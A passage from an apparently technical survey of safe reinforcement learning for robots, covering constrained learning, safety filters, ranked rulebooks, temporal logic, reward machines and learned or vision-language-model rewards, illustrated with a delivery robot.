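To update λ, the algorithm has to estimate how often the robot collides. If each estimate uses 10,000 trips and the robot exactly meets the limit, about 90% of estimates will contain no collisions, and λ will fall. Most of the rest will contain one collision, which gives an estimate of ten times the permitted rate, and λ will jump. To be 95% confident that a policy meets the limit, a team would need about 300,000 trips without a collision. At 1,000 seconds each, that is nine and a half years of continuous driving, which only a simulator can provide.

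A step size that suits the end of training can be far too large at the start. An untrained robot that crashes on half its trips exceeds the limit by about 0.5, so with η = 10¹⁰ a single update raises λ by about five billion. With λ that high, the robot stays parked. Its collision rate is then zero, but λ falls by only 100,000 per update, so undoing that increase would take about 50,000 updates.

Kim and colleagues avoid this by temporarily relaxing the limit. For each update, they set the limit d to the final limit or a value slightly above the robot's current cost J_C, whichever is higher. They also replace the multiplier with a logarithmic barrier, adding log(d − J_C)/t to the objective for each limit, where t sets how sharply the barrier rises. This amounts to penalizing collisions with a weight of 1/(t·(d − J_C)), which is small when the robot is well within the limit and grows rapidly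 as it gets close.

Discounting can also make the limit looser than intended. Kim et al. and Jiang et al. both discount costs in the same way as rewards. With γ = 0.99 and one-second steps, a collision 500 seconds into the delivery, at the halfway point, counts as only 0.0066 of a collision. A designer who set d = 1/100,000 would therefore allow about 150 times as many collisions at that point as intended. The team should check the finished policy against an undiscounted count of collisions.

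Designers can get more data by limiting near misses instead of collisions, for example by allowing at most ten seconds per trip within 1 m of a person. But nobody knows in advance how many such seconds correspond to one collision in 100,000 trips, and the relationship may change as the policy learns. Time spent near people is then a proxy for collisions, with the same faults as a proxy reward. A city council would also find this limit harder to judge than a number of collisions.

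### Benchmarks and walking robots

OpenAI released a set of tests called Safety Gym in 2019. The accompanying paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe training. Safety Gym has 18 simulated environments, in which a robot earns reward for a task and incurs a separate cost for unsafe events such as running into clutter. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithms of the time easily solved the simplest environments but could not handle the hardest. Ji, Zhang and colleagues introduced a successor in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023).

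Oh and colleagues used this successor to compare Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a well-known algorithm for CMDPs, with an ordinary algorithm whose only safety measure was to end the episode after a violation. In one task, a small simulated car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it followed a circle inside a wall. After the same amount of training, CPO had caused more violations than the ordinary algorithm in the goal task and fewer in the circle task. It also learned far more slowly. These counts show that a limit on the finished policy gives little protection during training. They don't mean that CPO failed at its own task, because it is designed to keep violations within a budget, not to avoid them all.

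For legged robots, the main argument for limits is that they save the designer time. Kim and colleagues trained controllers with three reward terms, for following speed commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. They expressed everything else as 11 limits on quantities such as joint angles, body contact with the ground and foot height. This made 14 terms in total, compared with 12 in their reward-only version, but most of the limits have a physical meaning. To make a robot lift its feet at least 10 cm, the designer enters 10 cm, and the limits for the motors come from the manufacturer's file.

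They trained seven simulated robots, weighing from 11 to 135 kg, and changed only one reward coefficient between them. They also had to adjust some limits for each robot's size, and they set the hip range for the two-legged Atlas by watching videos of it walking. Two of the robots also walked outdoors. In about 25 minutes of data from one of these, the joints were outside their permitted angles 0.7% of the time, below the limit of 2.5%. The limit wasn't zero because zero is hard to achieve with a policy that chooses actions partly at random.

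Whether a robot stays within its limits also depends on the algorithm's settings. When Kim and colleagues made the barrier ten times sharper, unwanted body motion averaged 0.45 m/s, above its limit of 0.35 m/s. *CaT* (2024) takes a simpler approach, in which breaking a limit may end the episode, so the robot loses its future rewards. Robots trained this way earned more reward and kept within torque limits better than those trained with an algorithm designed for constraints. But when the researchers enforced the limits too strictly, learning failed completely.

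### Filters that override the policy

Safety filters like the one on the guide robot Milo often use a control barrier function, which measures the robot's margin of safety. Here h is positive when the robot is safe, the opposite of the sign in the reachability example. The filter accepts only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. The robot may approach danger quickly when the margin is large, but must slow down as it shrinks. Suppose h is the delivery robot's distance from a litter bin minus 50 cm, and α is 1 per second. With 2 m of margin the robot can drive at full speed, with 30 cm it may approach at no more than 0.3 m/s, and at zero it has to stop approaching.

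In the drone study by Naeem and Haque, the learned policy proposes a velocity ten times a second. The filter then finds the closest velocity that satisfies the barrier condition for obstacles. A second condition, called a control Lyapunov function, draws the drone towards its target, but the filter may relax this condition when it conflicts with avoiding obstacles. They ran 100 simulated flights of each type among 40 fixed and 10 moving obstacles, without retraining the policy for this crowded area.

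| Controller | Successes, fixed target | Collisions, fixed target | Successes, moving target | Collisions, moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, one decision per second | 44 | 2 | 65 | 4 |
| Policy alone, ten decisions per second | 73 | 4 | 79 | 3 |
| Policy with pull towards the target | 75 | 24 | 59 | 38 |
| Policy with pull and barrier | 99 | 1 | 98 | 2 |

The rise from 44 to 99 successes comes mainly from preventing failures other than collisions. Without the filter, the drone usually failed by leaving the permitted area or running out of time, and deciding more often prevented many of these failures. The barrier's effect is clearest in the last two rows, where collisions fall from 24 to 1 and from 38 to 2. Compared with the policy alone, the difference in collisions is too small to distinguish from chance.

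A filter needs an accurate model of how the robot moves. Naeem and Haque's barrier depends only on position, which works if the drone can change velocity almost immediately. A heavy vehicle also needs room to brake, so Shu and colleagues subtract a term proportional to speed from the margin in their highway planner.

The robot also has to be fast enough. Naeem and Haque show that the drone's top speed must be at least the obstacle's speed plus the rate at which its measured radius grows. When they removed the speed cap in simulation, there were no collisions. If the delivery robot's top speed is 1 m/s, it can't meet this condition for a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, so avoiding a collision depends on the pedestrian stepping aside.

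Reliable sensing matters just as much. The drone's filter draws one circle around all nearby points that its distance sensor detects. When there are obstacles on both sides, that circle can contain the drone, so the formula treats the drone as already inside an obstacle. A filter also can't react to a glass door that its sensor misses.

Sometimes no action satisfies all the conditions, so Shu and colleagues let their planner violate the barrier condition for a penalty. They partly attribute the failures of two rival systems to planners that can't do this. Reducing this leeway lowered their own system's success rate from 97.5% to 90% in the lightest of three traffic settings. Allowing violations helps the planner find a solution more often, but it means the planner can't guarantee that the car stays in the safe set.

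### Whether a filter makes reward errors harmless

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter need not reduce performance. Such a filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one. An action is safe if the robot can still avoid failure afterwards. If training starts in a safe state and the environment doesn't change, a policy that is optimal with the filter in place earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. In their experiments, one filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency stop, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs on either task. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some, though fewer than occurred with either algorithm without a filter.

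A filter of the first kind removes one important class of reward error. Even if C is too low, the robot can't drive into a litter bin. But the theorem compares policies by the reward function the designer wrote, so if that function is faulty, the robot learns whichever safe policy scores best on the faulty function. The delivery robot would still cross the new lawn, drive in circles for points or force a wheelchair user off the kerb, unless the designer had listed these as failures. Stopping isn't always safe either, for example on a level crossing.

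Shu and colleagues' results suggest that the reward still matters even with a safety filter. With the same planner and a simpler reward function, the success rate fell from 97.5% to 92.5% in the lightest traffic and from 92.5% to 85% in heavier traffic, but stayed at 80% in the heaviest. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 runs per setting, so each drop may reflect only two or three runs.

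Training with a filter can also make the robot depend on it. The reward depends only on the action the robot carries out, so a policy that proposes driving into a person gets the same reward as one that proposes braking if the filter brakes in both cases. If the sensor later fails to detect someone, the robot may drive into them. Naeem and Haque avoided this by training without the filter, but then the theorem doesn't apply. Oh and colleagues also cite studies in which such policies kept proposing unsafe actions that the filter kept overriding, so the robot wavered.

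A small penalty for each override during training might help with both problems. With a perfect filter, the penalty would not change the robot's best behaviour, because the policy could always avoid it by proposing the filter's replacement action itself.

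## Rules ranked by priority and rules about sequences of events

A designer who wants safety to come first even when the delivery robot is within its collision limit can rank the outcomes by priority, usually in a lexicographic order. The robot compares two options on the most important measure first, and uses a less important measure only if the options are equal on every measure above it.

Suppose the designer has the robot minimize, in order of priority, seconds spent within 50 cm of a person, seconds spent on grass, and travel time. One route takes 900 seconds but includes one second within 50 cm of a person. Another takes 1,000 seconds, 30 of them on grass. A third takes 1,400 seconds and avoids both. The robot takes the third route, and would do so however long it took.

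### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a way to rank rules by priority for the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that gives any course of events a number, which is zero if the car complies and larger for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

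In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle but can swerve around it by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car swerves. If crossing the line were strictly banned, the car would have no permitted way to avoid the collision. Censi and colleagues don't rule out any outcome completely, because a car in an emergency may have only bad options and must still pick one.

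For the same reason, a rule should measure how bad a violation is. If the collision rule recorded only whether the car hit someone, a car that could no longer avoid a pedestrian would get no credit under that rule for braking. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a slower impact counts as a smaller violation.

The ranking can be contentious. In a second version of the example, an oncoming car occupies the other lane. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. If the obstacle were a pedestrian who had stepped into the road, and the pedestrian counted as at fault under the rule, this ranking would make the car hit a person to avoid hitting another car. Ranking a rule against harming people above both could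 prevent that. Ideally, Censi and colleagues would have national regulations set such priorities after public debate.

A rulebook may also leave some rules unranked relative to each other. Suppose a car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or give it more room by crossing the lane boundary. If getting past ranks highest and there is no ranking between clearance and lane keeping, both ways of passing are better than stopping, but neither is better than the other. Ranking lane keeping above clearance makes the car squeeze past, and ranking clearance higher makes it cross the boundary. *ScenicRules* (2026) describes a way to adjust priorities using human judgements. Its algorithm tries swapping pairs of rule groups, keeps the swap that most improves agreement with the judgements, and repeats until no swap improves it. The adjusted rulebooks agreed with people significantly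 more often than the original one.

### When large weights can replace a ranking

Many designers try to get the effect of ranked rules from a weighted sum by making one weight very large. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, gives collisions a large penalty so that avoiding them outweighs every other objective.

A modest collision penalty is enough to rank finished trips. With the delivery robot's original points and C = 101, even a trip that ends in a crash on the doorstep scores below zero, so every trip with a crash ranks below every trip without one. But before a trip, the robot has to choose between different chances of a crash, and by the indifference calculation it would still accept about one collision per kilometre at C = 101. Under a lexicographic order that put the chance of a crash first, it would reject any extra risk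 of a crash.

For a fixed, finite list of policies, a large enough penalty C always selects the same policy as the ranking. In the earlier choice between the market street and the collision-free detour worth 90 points, any C above 500,000 selects the detour. If the list also includes a quiet lane worth 95 points with one collision per 100 million trips, C must exceed 500 million. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) makes a similar point about linear programmes, where a large enough constant reproduces the ranked optimum but the known values for that constant depend on the problem. If the options' collision risks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite C is large enough for all of them.

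The shape of the penalty also affects whether the robot follows a rule completely. Suppose the robot gains 10 points for every metre it intrudes into a pedestrian's space and loses w points per metre as a penalty. If w is above 10, it scores highest by staying out completely. If the penalty is instead w times the square of the intrusion, it scores highest by intruding 5/w metres. That is 5 cm at w = 100 and 5 mm at w = 1,000, and no finite w reduces it to zero.

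Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, prove general versions of both results for planners that recompute a vehicle's path many times a second. An exact ranking with L levels needs L + 1 optimisations each time, whereas a weighted sum needs one. They tested a rulebook of 25 rules in simulated driving, with safety above law and law above comfort. Engineers usually separate such levels with weights like 100:10:1. In nine of the eleven kinds of scenario where the team could calculate suitable weights, those weights were nearly equal, at 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1. Where the calculation set a minimum for the comfort weight, that minimum was about 89, and the usual method supplied 10.

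No single set of these weights worked at every sampled moment of an episode, and at least half of the sets had stopped working by the next sample. A reward function normally keeps the same weights throughout training, so this result is discouraging for anyone hoping to build a ranking into one. However, Hajieghrary and colleagues studied a planner, and a learned policy may not need an exact match at every moment.

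Other designs do not rank the rules at all. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) averages a car's scores over all the traffic rules that apply at the moment, with a small bonus for the fraction it satisfies. Breaking one rule therefore lowers the score less when many others apply, as at a busy junction, where the penalty should be larger.

### Training from ranked rules

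*LexiSafe* (2026) trains policies on recorded data in phases. The algorithm first reduces the highest-ranked cost, then the next, and improves the reward only while the costs stay within their limits. In a simulated driving task with costs for crashes and speeding, it brought whichever cost ranked first under control before reducing the other. The researchers also tried a weighted sum, with the speeding weight fixed at 1 and a range of crash weights. Raising the crash weight didn't reliably reduce violations, and none of the weights tested matched the safety of the ranked version.

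A larger crash weight can't make the optimal policy crash more, so the problem is probably in the training. A huge weight on rare events can make learning unstable, as with the very large values of C discussed earlier. Ranking the rules may therefore help in practice even where some weight would give the right answer in theory.

In a different paper, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) rank objectives at each decision a simulated car makes. For each action, the algorithm learns the whole distribution of returns under each objective. It compares these distributions in pairs and uses the priorities to narrow down the actions that no other action beats. Comparing distributions lets the car distinguish an action with a small chance of disaster from one with the same average return but no such chance.

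### Scoring a whole trip

Some requirements concern the order and timing of events. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing them down. For the delivery robot, a designer might write:

G(d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0, 1500](at the door)

Here G means "always", F means "eventually, within the stated number of seconds", ∧ means "and", and d is the distance in metres to the nearest person. The robot must always stay at least 0.5 m from people and reach the door within 1,500 seconds. Writing the rule this precisely reveals a mistake, because the customer has to come closer than 0.5 m to take the meal. The designer should leave the customer out of d.

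STL also gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) sets out the basic rules. A condition such as d ≥ 0.5 scores d − 0.5, "and" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. If the robot's closest pass is 0.3 m, the requirement "always d ≥ 0.5" scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, even if the robot kept a safe distance for the rest of the trip.

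Suppose the designer scores punctuality by the number of seconds to spare. The table compares three runs, assuming that a light bump doesn't end the trip.

| Run | Distance margin | Time margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pass 0.3 m, arrives after 1,000 seconds | −0.2 m | 500 s | −0.2 |
| Bumps into someone, arrives after 1,000 seconds | −0.5 m | 500 s | −0.5 |
| Closest pass 0.6 m, arrives after 1,501 seconds | 0.1 m | −1 s | −1 |

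Arriving one second late scores worse than bumping into a pedestrian. If the designer measured time in hours, the late run would score about −0.0003 and rank first. Standard STL avoids seconds by measuring how near the robot gets to the door before the deadline. But if "at the door" means within 1 m, a robot that is still 3 m away at the deadline scores −2 and still ranks below the one that bumped into someone. The designer could divide each margin by a scale, but choosing the scales amounts to choosing weights. It is better to put the two requirements in a rulebook, with distance from pedestrians first, because the designer then doesn't have to compare metres with seconds.

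Like the reachability value, robustness depends only on the worst moment. A robot that passes one person at 0.3 m scores the same as one that passes 40 people at 0.3 m. After the first such pass, giving other people more room does not raise the robot's score.

A learning algorithm also needs some signal before the trip ends, when part of the score is still unknown. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), which includes a highway driving task, uses an interval that must contain the final score. For example, once the delivery robot has passed someone at 0.3 m, its final score on the distance rule can be no higher than −0.2 and no lower than −0.5, the score for contact. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) instead builds a reward from "spatiotemporal tubes", regions that change over time and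 guide the robot towards satisfying the formula.

### Reward machines

Suppose the delivery robot must first collect the meal from a kitchen. If the reward depends only on position, a robot that earns 100 points at the door will learn to go straight there without the meal, so the reward has to depend on what has already happened.

A reward machine supplies this memory. It has a small set of states, separate from the robot's own state, and moves between them when certain events occur, giving a reward with each move. For this task it needs three states.

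| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaches the door | Empty | 0 |
| Empty | Collects the meal | Loaded | 0 |
| Loaded | Reaches the door | Finished | 100 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged and earns no reward. If the policy receives the machine's state as well as the robot's position, each reward again depends only on the current situation and the next event. Standard learning algorithms then work as usual, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains.

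A reward machine has finite memory, and *Reward Machines* (2020) shows that it can distinguish histories only by patterns that a finite set of regular expressions can describe. It can record whether the robot has disturbed anyone three times, but it can't keep an unlimited count. An ordinary reward machine also can't represent noisy rewards, so the 2025 paper lets the machine's outputs vary at random. For a real robot, wrong inputs are probably a bigger problem. If a faulty weight sensor reports that the meal is on board when it isn't, the machine moves to "loaded" and the robot earns 100 points without delivering the meal.

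### Whether one number per step is enough

All these methods add something to the ordinary reward function, which gives one number per step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can well be thought of as maximising the expected sum of these numbers. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the exact assumptions this requires. They start from preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories.

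Four premises come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Completeness requires the designer to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them, so the designer can't call a frightened child and a cold meal incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that anyone who writes a reward function gives up that option. Transitivity rules out circular preferences.

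Independence is the premise that if the designer prefers A to B, mixing the same chance of some third option into both doesn't change the preference. Limits on expected cost violate it. Under a limit of one collision per 100,000 trips, the designer prefers the detour to the market street, which breaks the limit. But if the robot takes the detour on half its trips regardless, the designer now prefers the market street for the other half, because the earlier coin toss between the two routes stays within the limit and earns more than the detour alone.

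Under the fourth premise, continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is delivery, B is staying parked and C is a crash, that gamble is the indifference point.

These four premises guarantee one number for each complete history. They don't guarantee that the number is a sum of rewards that each depend only on the latest step. For that, Bowling and colleagues add temporal γ-indifference. It says that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whichever histories they are. Together the five premises are equivalent to the existence of a reward r and a discount γ for which

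u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where u is the value of a history and h is everything after step t. Apart from the upper limit of 1 on γ, the fifth premise amounts to a condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had used earlier: what has already happened never reverses a preference about what comes next. The kitchen task violates this if a history records only the robot's position, because driving to the door is worthwhile after a visit to the kitchen and pointless before it.

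### Tasks that no reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found tasks that no reward based only on the current state and action can express. One is to always move in the same direction through a grid, whichever direction that is. A similar rule for the delivery robot would be to pass everyone on the same side, so that pedestrians know what to expect. With two pedestrians on the route, the acceptable policies are left–left and right–right. If the robot earns a fixed reward for each side at each pedestrian, the returns of left–left and right–right add up to the same total as those of left–right and right–left. The two consistent policies therefore can't both have higher returns than the two inconsistent ones.

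Such cases are not rare in small problems. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, there were some sets for which no reward function made the chosen policies equally good and all others worse. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, though the designer must know the environment exactly.

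Bowling and colleagues reply that an example like this violates their fifth premise, and that adding information to the state can fix the violation. For the delivery robot, the state could include the side on which it passed the first pedestrian, which a reward machine would store. The reply is convincing here, but the designer must notice the missing information before training.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards does. A single reward therefore can't express lexicographic orders or minimum thresholds, except in trivial cases. They also show that, at least when γ is 0.5 or more, no new reward function can reproduce the curved utility functions that economists apply to returns to model risk aversion. For example, a designer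 who prefers a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing can't in general get this preference by transforming the reward.

Their third kind of task concerns what the robot could do, such as always being able to return to where it started, whether or not it does. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising states from which return is impossible. No single reward does so in every environment, because those states differ. Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to the environment, so their theorem doesn't cover such tasks. The reachability value in the previous section is one way to calculate which states allow return.

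Much of the disagreement depends on what it means for a reward function to express a task. Skalse and Abate concede that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward function. But they require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training on a complex task rarely finds the best one. This is the right standard for safety-critical robots, because every robot on a real pavement runs an imperfect policy.

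### Small risks to life

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises the question of whether objectives that violate the premises are reasonable or whether the violation shows they are flawed. For robots near people, continuity is the premise most worth testing.

Some people hold that no saving of time can outweigh a death. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) formalises this view with an axiom called Safety First, under which a gamble with any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble with none. This axiom violates continuity. Suppose a prompt delivery is better than a late one, and the unsafe outcome is a pedestrian's death. Continuity would require some gamble between prompt delivery and death to be exactly as good as a late delivery. But any chance of death makes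 the gamble worse than the late delivery, and removing that chance makes it better.

Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that someone who drops continuity but keeps the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern premises can still maximise expected utility, with utility as a list of numbers compared lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough when there is a single unsafe outcome. The probability of safety comes first, and the expected reward breaks ties. They also prove that, with discounting, the best policy need not be random and is the same wherever the robot starts. Neither property is guaranteed under a limit on expected cost.

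If each delivery carries a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone, and staying parked carries none, Safety First keeps the robot parked even when it is carrying insulin. The usual objection is that people accept small risks of death whenever they travel. Defenders can answer that pedestrians, unlike travellers, have not agreed to the risk. But most countries also let drivers impose small risks on pedestrians to run ordinary errands. At that risk, society accepts about one death per 100 million errands in exchange for what they achieve.

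A designer could keep the ranking but ignore risks below some threshold. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) combines priorities with thresholds on risk. The threshold must apply to the whole trip. If it applied to each decision, a robot that decides ten times a second could take 10,000 risks just under the threshold in a 1,000-second delivery. As with a limit, extra risk is not penalized while the total stays below the threshold.

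Continuity therefore seems hard to give up for the risks that remain after a robot has taken every reasonable precaution. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where people refuse any trade-off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Ranked rules are easier to defend for violations the robot can foresee and avoid, such as driving over a lawn or into a person. A separate limit or penalty can then cover the remaining chance of a fatal accident.

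## Rewards learned from people or scored by vision-language models

Penalties, limits and ranked rules all require a designer to write down what the robot should avoid. Most people can tell considerate driving from rude driving, but few could write a formula that distinguishes them. An algorithm can instead learn the reward function, or part of it, from people's behaviour, their choices, or the designer's imperfect formula. Each approach depends on an assumption about the people involved.

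### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell studied in 2000, starts with demonstrations, such as recordings of a person steering the delivery robot by remote control. The algorithm looks for a reward function under which the person's behaviour is close to the best possible. This assumes that the person steers well. If the operator often clips a lawn by accident, the algorithm may assign a positive reward to driving on grass.

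Even flawless demonstrations fit many reward functions. A reward of zero at every step makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Or suppose the operator always chooses the collision-free detour from the earlier example, worth 90 points, over the market street. Any collision penalty C above 500,000 explains this choice, so the demonstrations can't distinguish C = 600,000 from C = 60,000,000. But if a new street opens that is worth 99 points, with one collision per million trips, the robot should take it under the first value and stay on the detour under the second.

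A common version of the method, by Ziebart and colleagues (2008), assumes that people choose better trajectories more often but not always. The probability of a trajectory ξ is proportional to exp(w·φ(ξ)), where φ(ξ) lists features such as metres driven on grass, and w lists their weights. This model rules out the zero reward unless the operator moves at random, but it still can't determine the weight of a feature that none of the available trajectories contains.

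### Learning from choices

Preference learning asks people which of two trajectories they prefer. Most methods then use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring τ₁ to τ₂ depends on the difference between their returns:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂))))

The algorithm adjusts the reward function to make the choices people made as probable as possible. It assumes that people compare returns and make more mistakes when the returns are close.

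In an earlier example, the delivery robot earned 52 points by crossing a new lawn and 50 by staying on the pavement. Under the model, these returns give a person only a 12% chance of preferring the pavement trip, since 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. Suppose people prefer it in 88% of comparisons. To fit their choices, the reward function must put the pavement trip 2 points ahead, for example by deducting 4 points for crossing the lawn.

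The size of the penalty is therefore inferred from how often people disagree, but hardly anyone would prefer a crash to a delivery. With C = 150, a delivery returns 100 and a crash halfway returns −100, so the model already gives the delivery a probability of almost 1, and raising C to 10,000,000 barely improves the fit. If the choices are unanimous, they set no upper limit on the penalty, and its final size depends on the algorithm's settings. The designer learns that a crash is worse than a delivery, but not how much risk of a crash is acceptable for a delivery. To learn this, the designer would have to ask about risk directly, for example by having people compare 100,000 trips that include one collision with 100,000 slower trips that include none.

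People may also judge the robot's decisions instead of its returns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites evidence that when people compare short segments, their choices follow regret, or how much worse the robot's actions were than the best ones available. Someone who watches the robot drive across a car park entrance without stopping may object even if it hits nothing. That objection is useful for safety, but an algorithm that assumes people compare returns may infer the wrong reward from it.

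### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer has already written as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

In one example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her practice maps contain no lava, so she never considers it. If the robot later meets lava and follows her reward function, it may drive into it.

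The method assumes that Alice is likely to write a reward function that produces good behaviour on the practice maps. If w̃ lists the weights she wrote and w* the weights she intended, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β·w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average amount of each terrain that a robot trained on w̃ crosses on the practice maps, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w*. The robot crosses no lava on those maps, so the lava term in w*·φ̃ is zero whatever its weight. Her formula is therefore evidence about dirt and grass but not about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

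A robot that is uncertain about the reward for crossing unfamiliar terrain may still cross it. Suppose the delivery robot comes to 3 m of wet concrete, which its designer never considered, and crossing it would save 40 seconds, worth 2 points. The robot assigns equal probability to rewards of −10, 0 and +10 points per metre of concrete. These average zero, so a robot that maximises its expected return crosses to gain the 2 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the trajectory with the best worst case across a sample of possible reward weights. In the worst case, crossing loses 28 points compared with the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

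"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. In another test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

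All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as the target before the reward function was applied. This is worrying because real robots often rely on such classifiers.

The same caution keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate with a giant pot of gold. On a pavement, the unfamiliar thing might be fallen leaves, snow or a new wheelchair ramp, and a meal-delivery robot that avoided all of them would complete few deliveries. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer when it is unsure. Their method must also solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder on a street.

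### Repairing a written reward

Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, combines a written reward with human choices. The designer supplies a proxy reward, and a neural network learns a correction g:

r(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, then collects trajectories from that policy and from a reference policy, such as an older controller. People compare trajectories from the two policies, the network updates g, and the cycle repeats. Each new policy learns behavior that the current reward scores too highly, so the comparisons tend to expose the reward's faults.

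If people prefer the pavement trip to the lawn trip, the algorithm could match that preference by raising the reward for the pavement or lowering the reward for the lawn. The method favours lowering the lawn's reward by penalising corrections to the preferred trajectory. It also penalises corrections to pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. Both penalties shrink over time, in case the proxy's fault is that it gives too little reward for something good.

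The researchers tested the method on the traffic, epidemic, insulin and tomato-watering simulations described earlier. They compared it with learning a reward from scratch, learning a correction without the extra penalties, and penalising departures from the reference policy. They scored each policy by its true return, scaled so that the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. Averaged over three runs, reward repair matched or beat every alternative by the end in all four simulations. After two corrections, it tied with learning from scratch in traffic and led in the other three simulations.

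Several of the methods compared with reward repair improved and then got worse as they received more preferences. A designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know when to stop adding them, so reward repair's steadier improvement may matter as much as its final score. Reward repair also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy. In the insulin simulation, however, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

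The researchers generated the choices in these experiments from the true reward using the Bradley–Terry model instead of collecting them from people, so the results show how the method performs when its assumption about people is correct. They also prove that the policy, once it stops changing, does at least as well as the reference policy, but the proof assumes that the choices follow regret without error.

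### A vision-language model as the judge

Training can require millions of judgements, far more than people can make. Some researchers therefore use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to score the robot's behaviour. This assumes that the model's associations between pictures and words match people's idea of good driving.

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from vision-language models to train a simulated car. One part of the score comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. CLIP compares an overhead view of the road with two fixed sentences, one describing a clear road and the other describing a collision between two cars. This part of the score is higher when the view matches the first sentence more closely and the second less closely.

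A second part covers pedestrians, cyclists and animals. When an object detector finds one in the front camera image, a larger model uses several recent frames to generate a description of the risk, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. CLIP then compares the camera image with this description and with the clear-road sentence. The two parts together give a score between 0 and 1, which sets the car's target speed as a fraction of its maximum. The reward for each step is the product of four factors, which measure how well the car matches the target speed, stays near the lane centre, points along the road and drives steadily.

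A large fixed penalty replaces this reward if there is a catastrophic event such as a collision. The vision-language models run only during training. Huang and colleagues note that such models take 0.5 to 2 seconds per judgement, while a car needs a new command every 20 to 100 ms.

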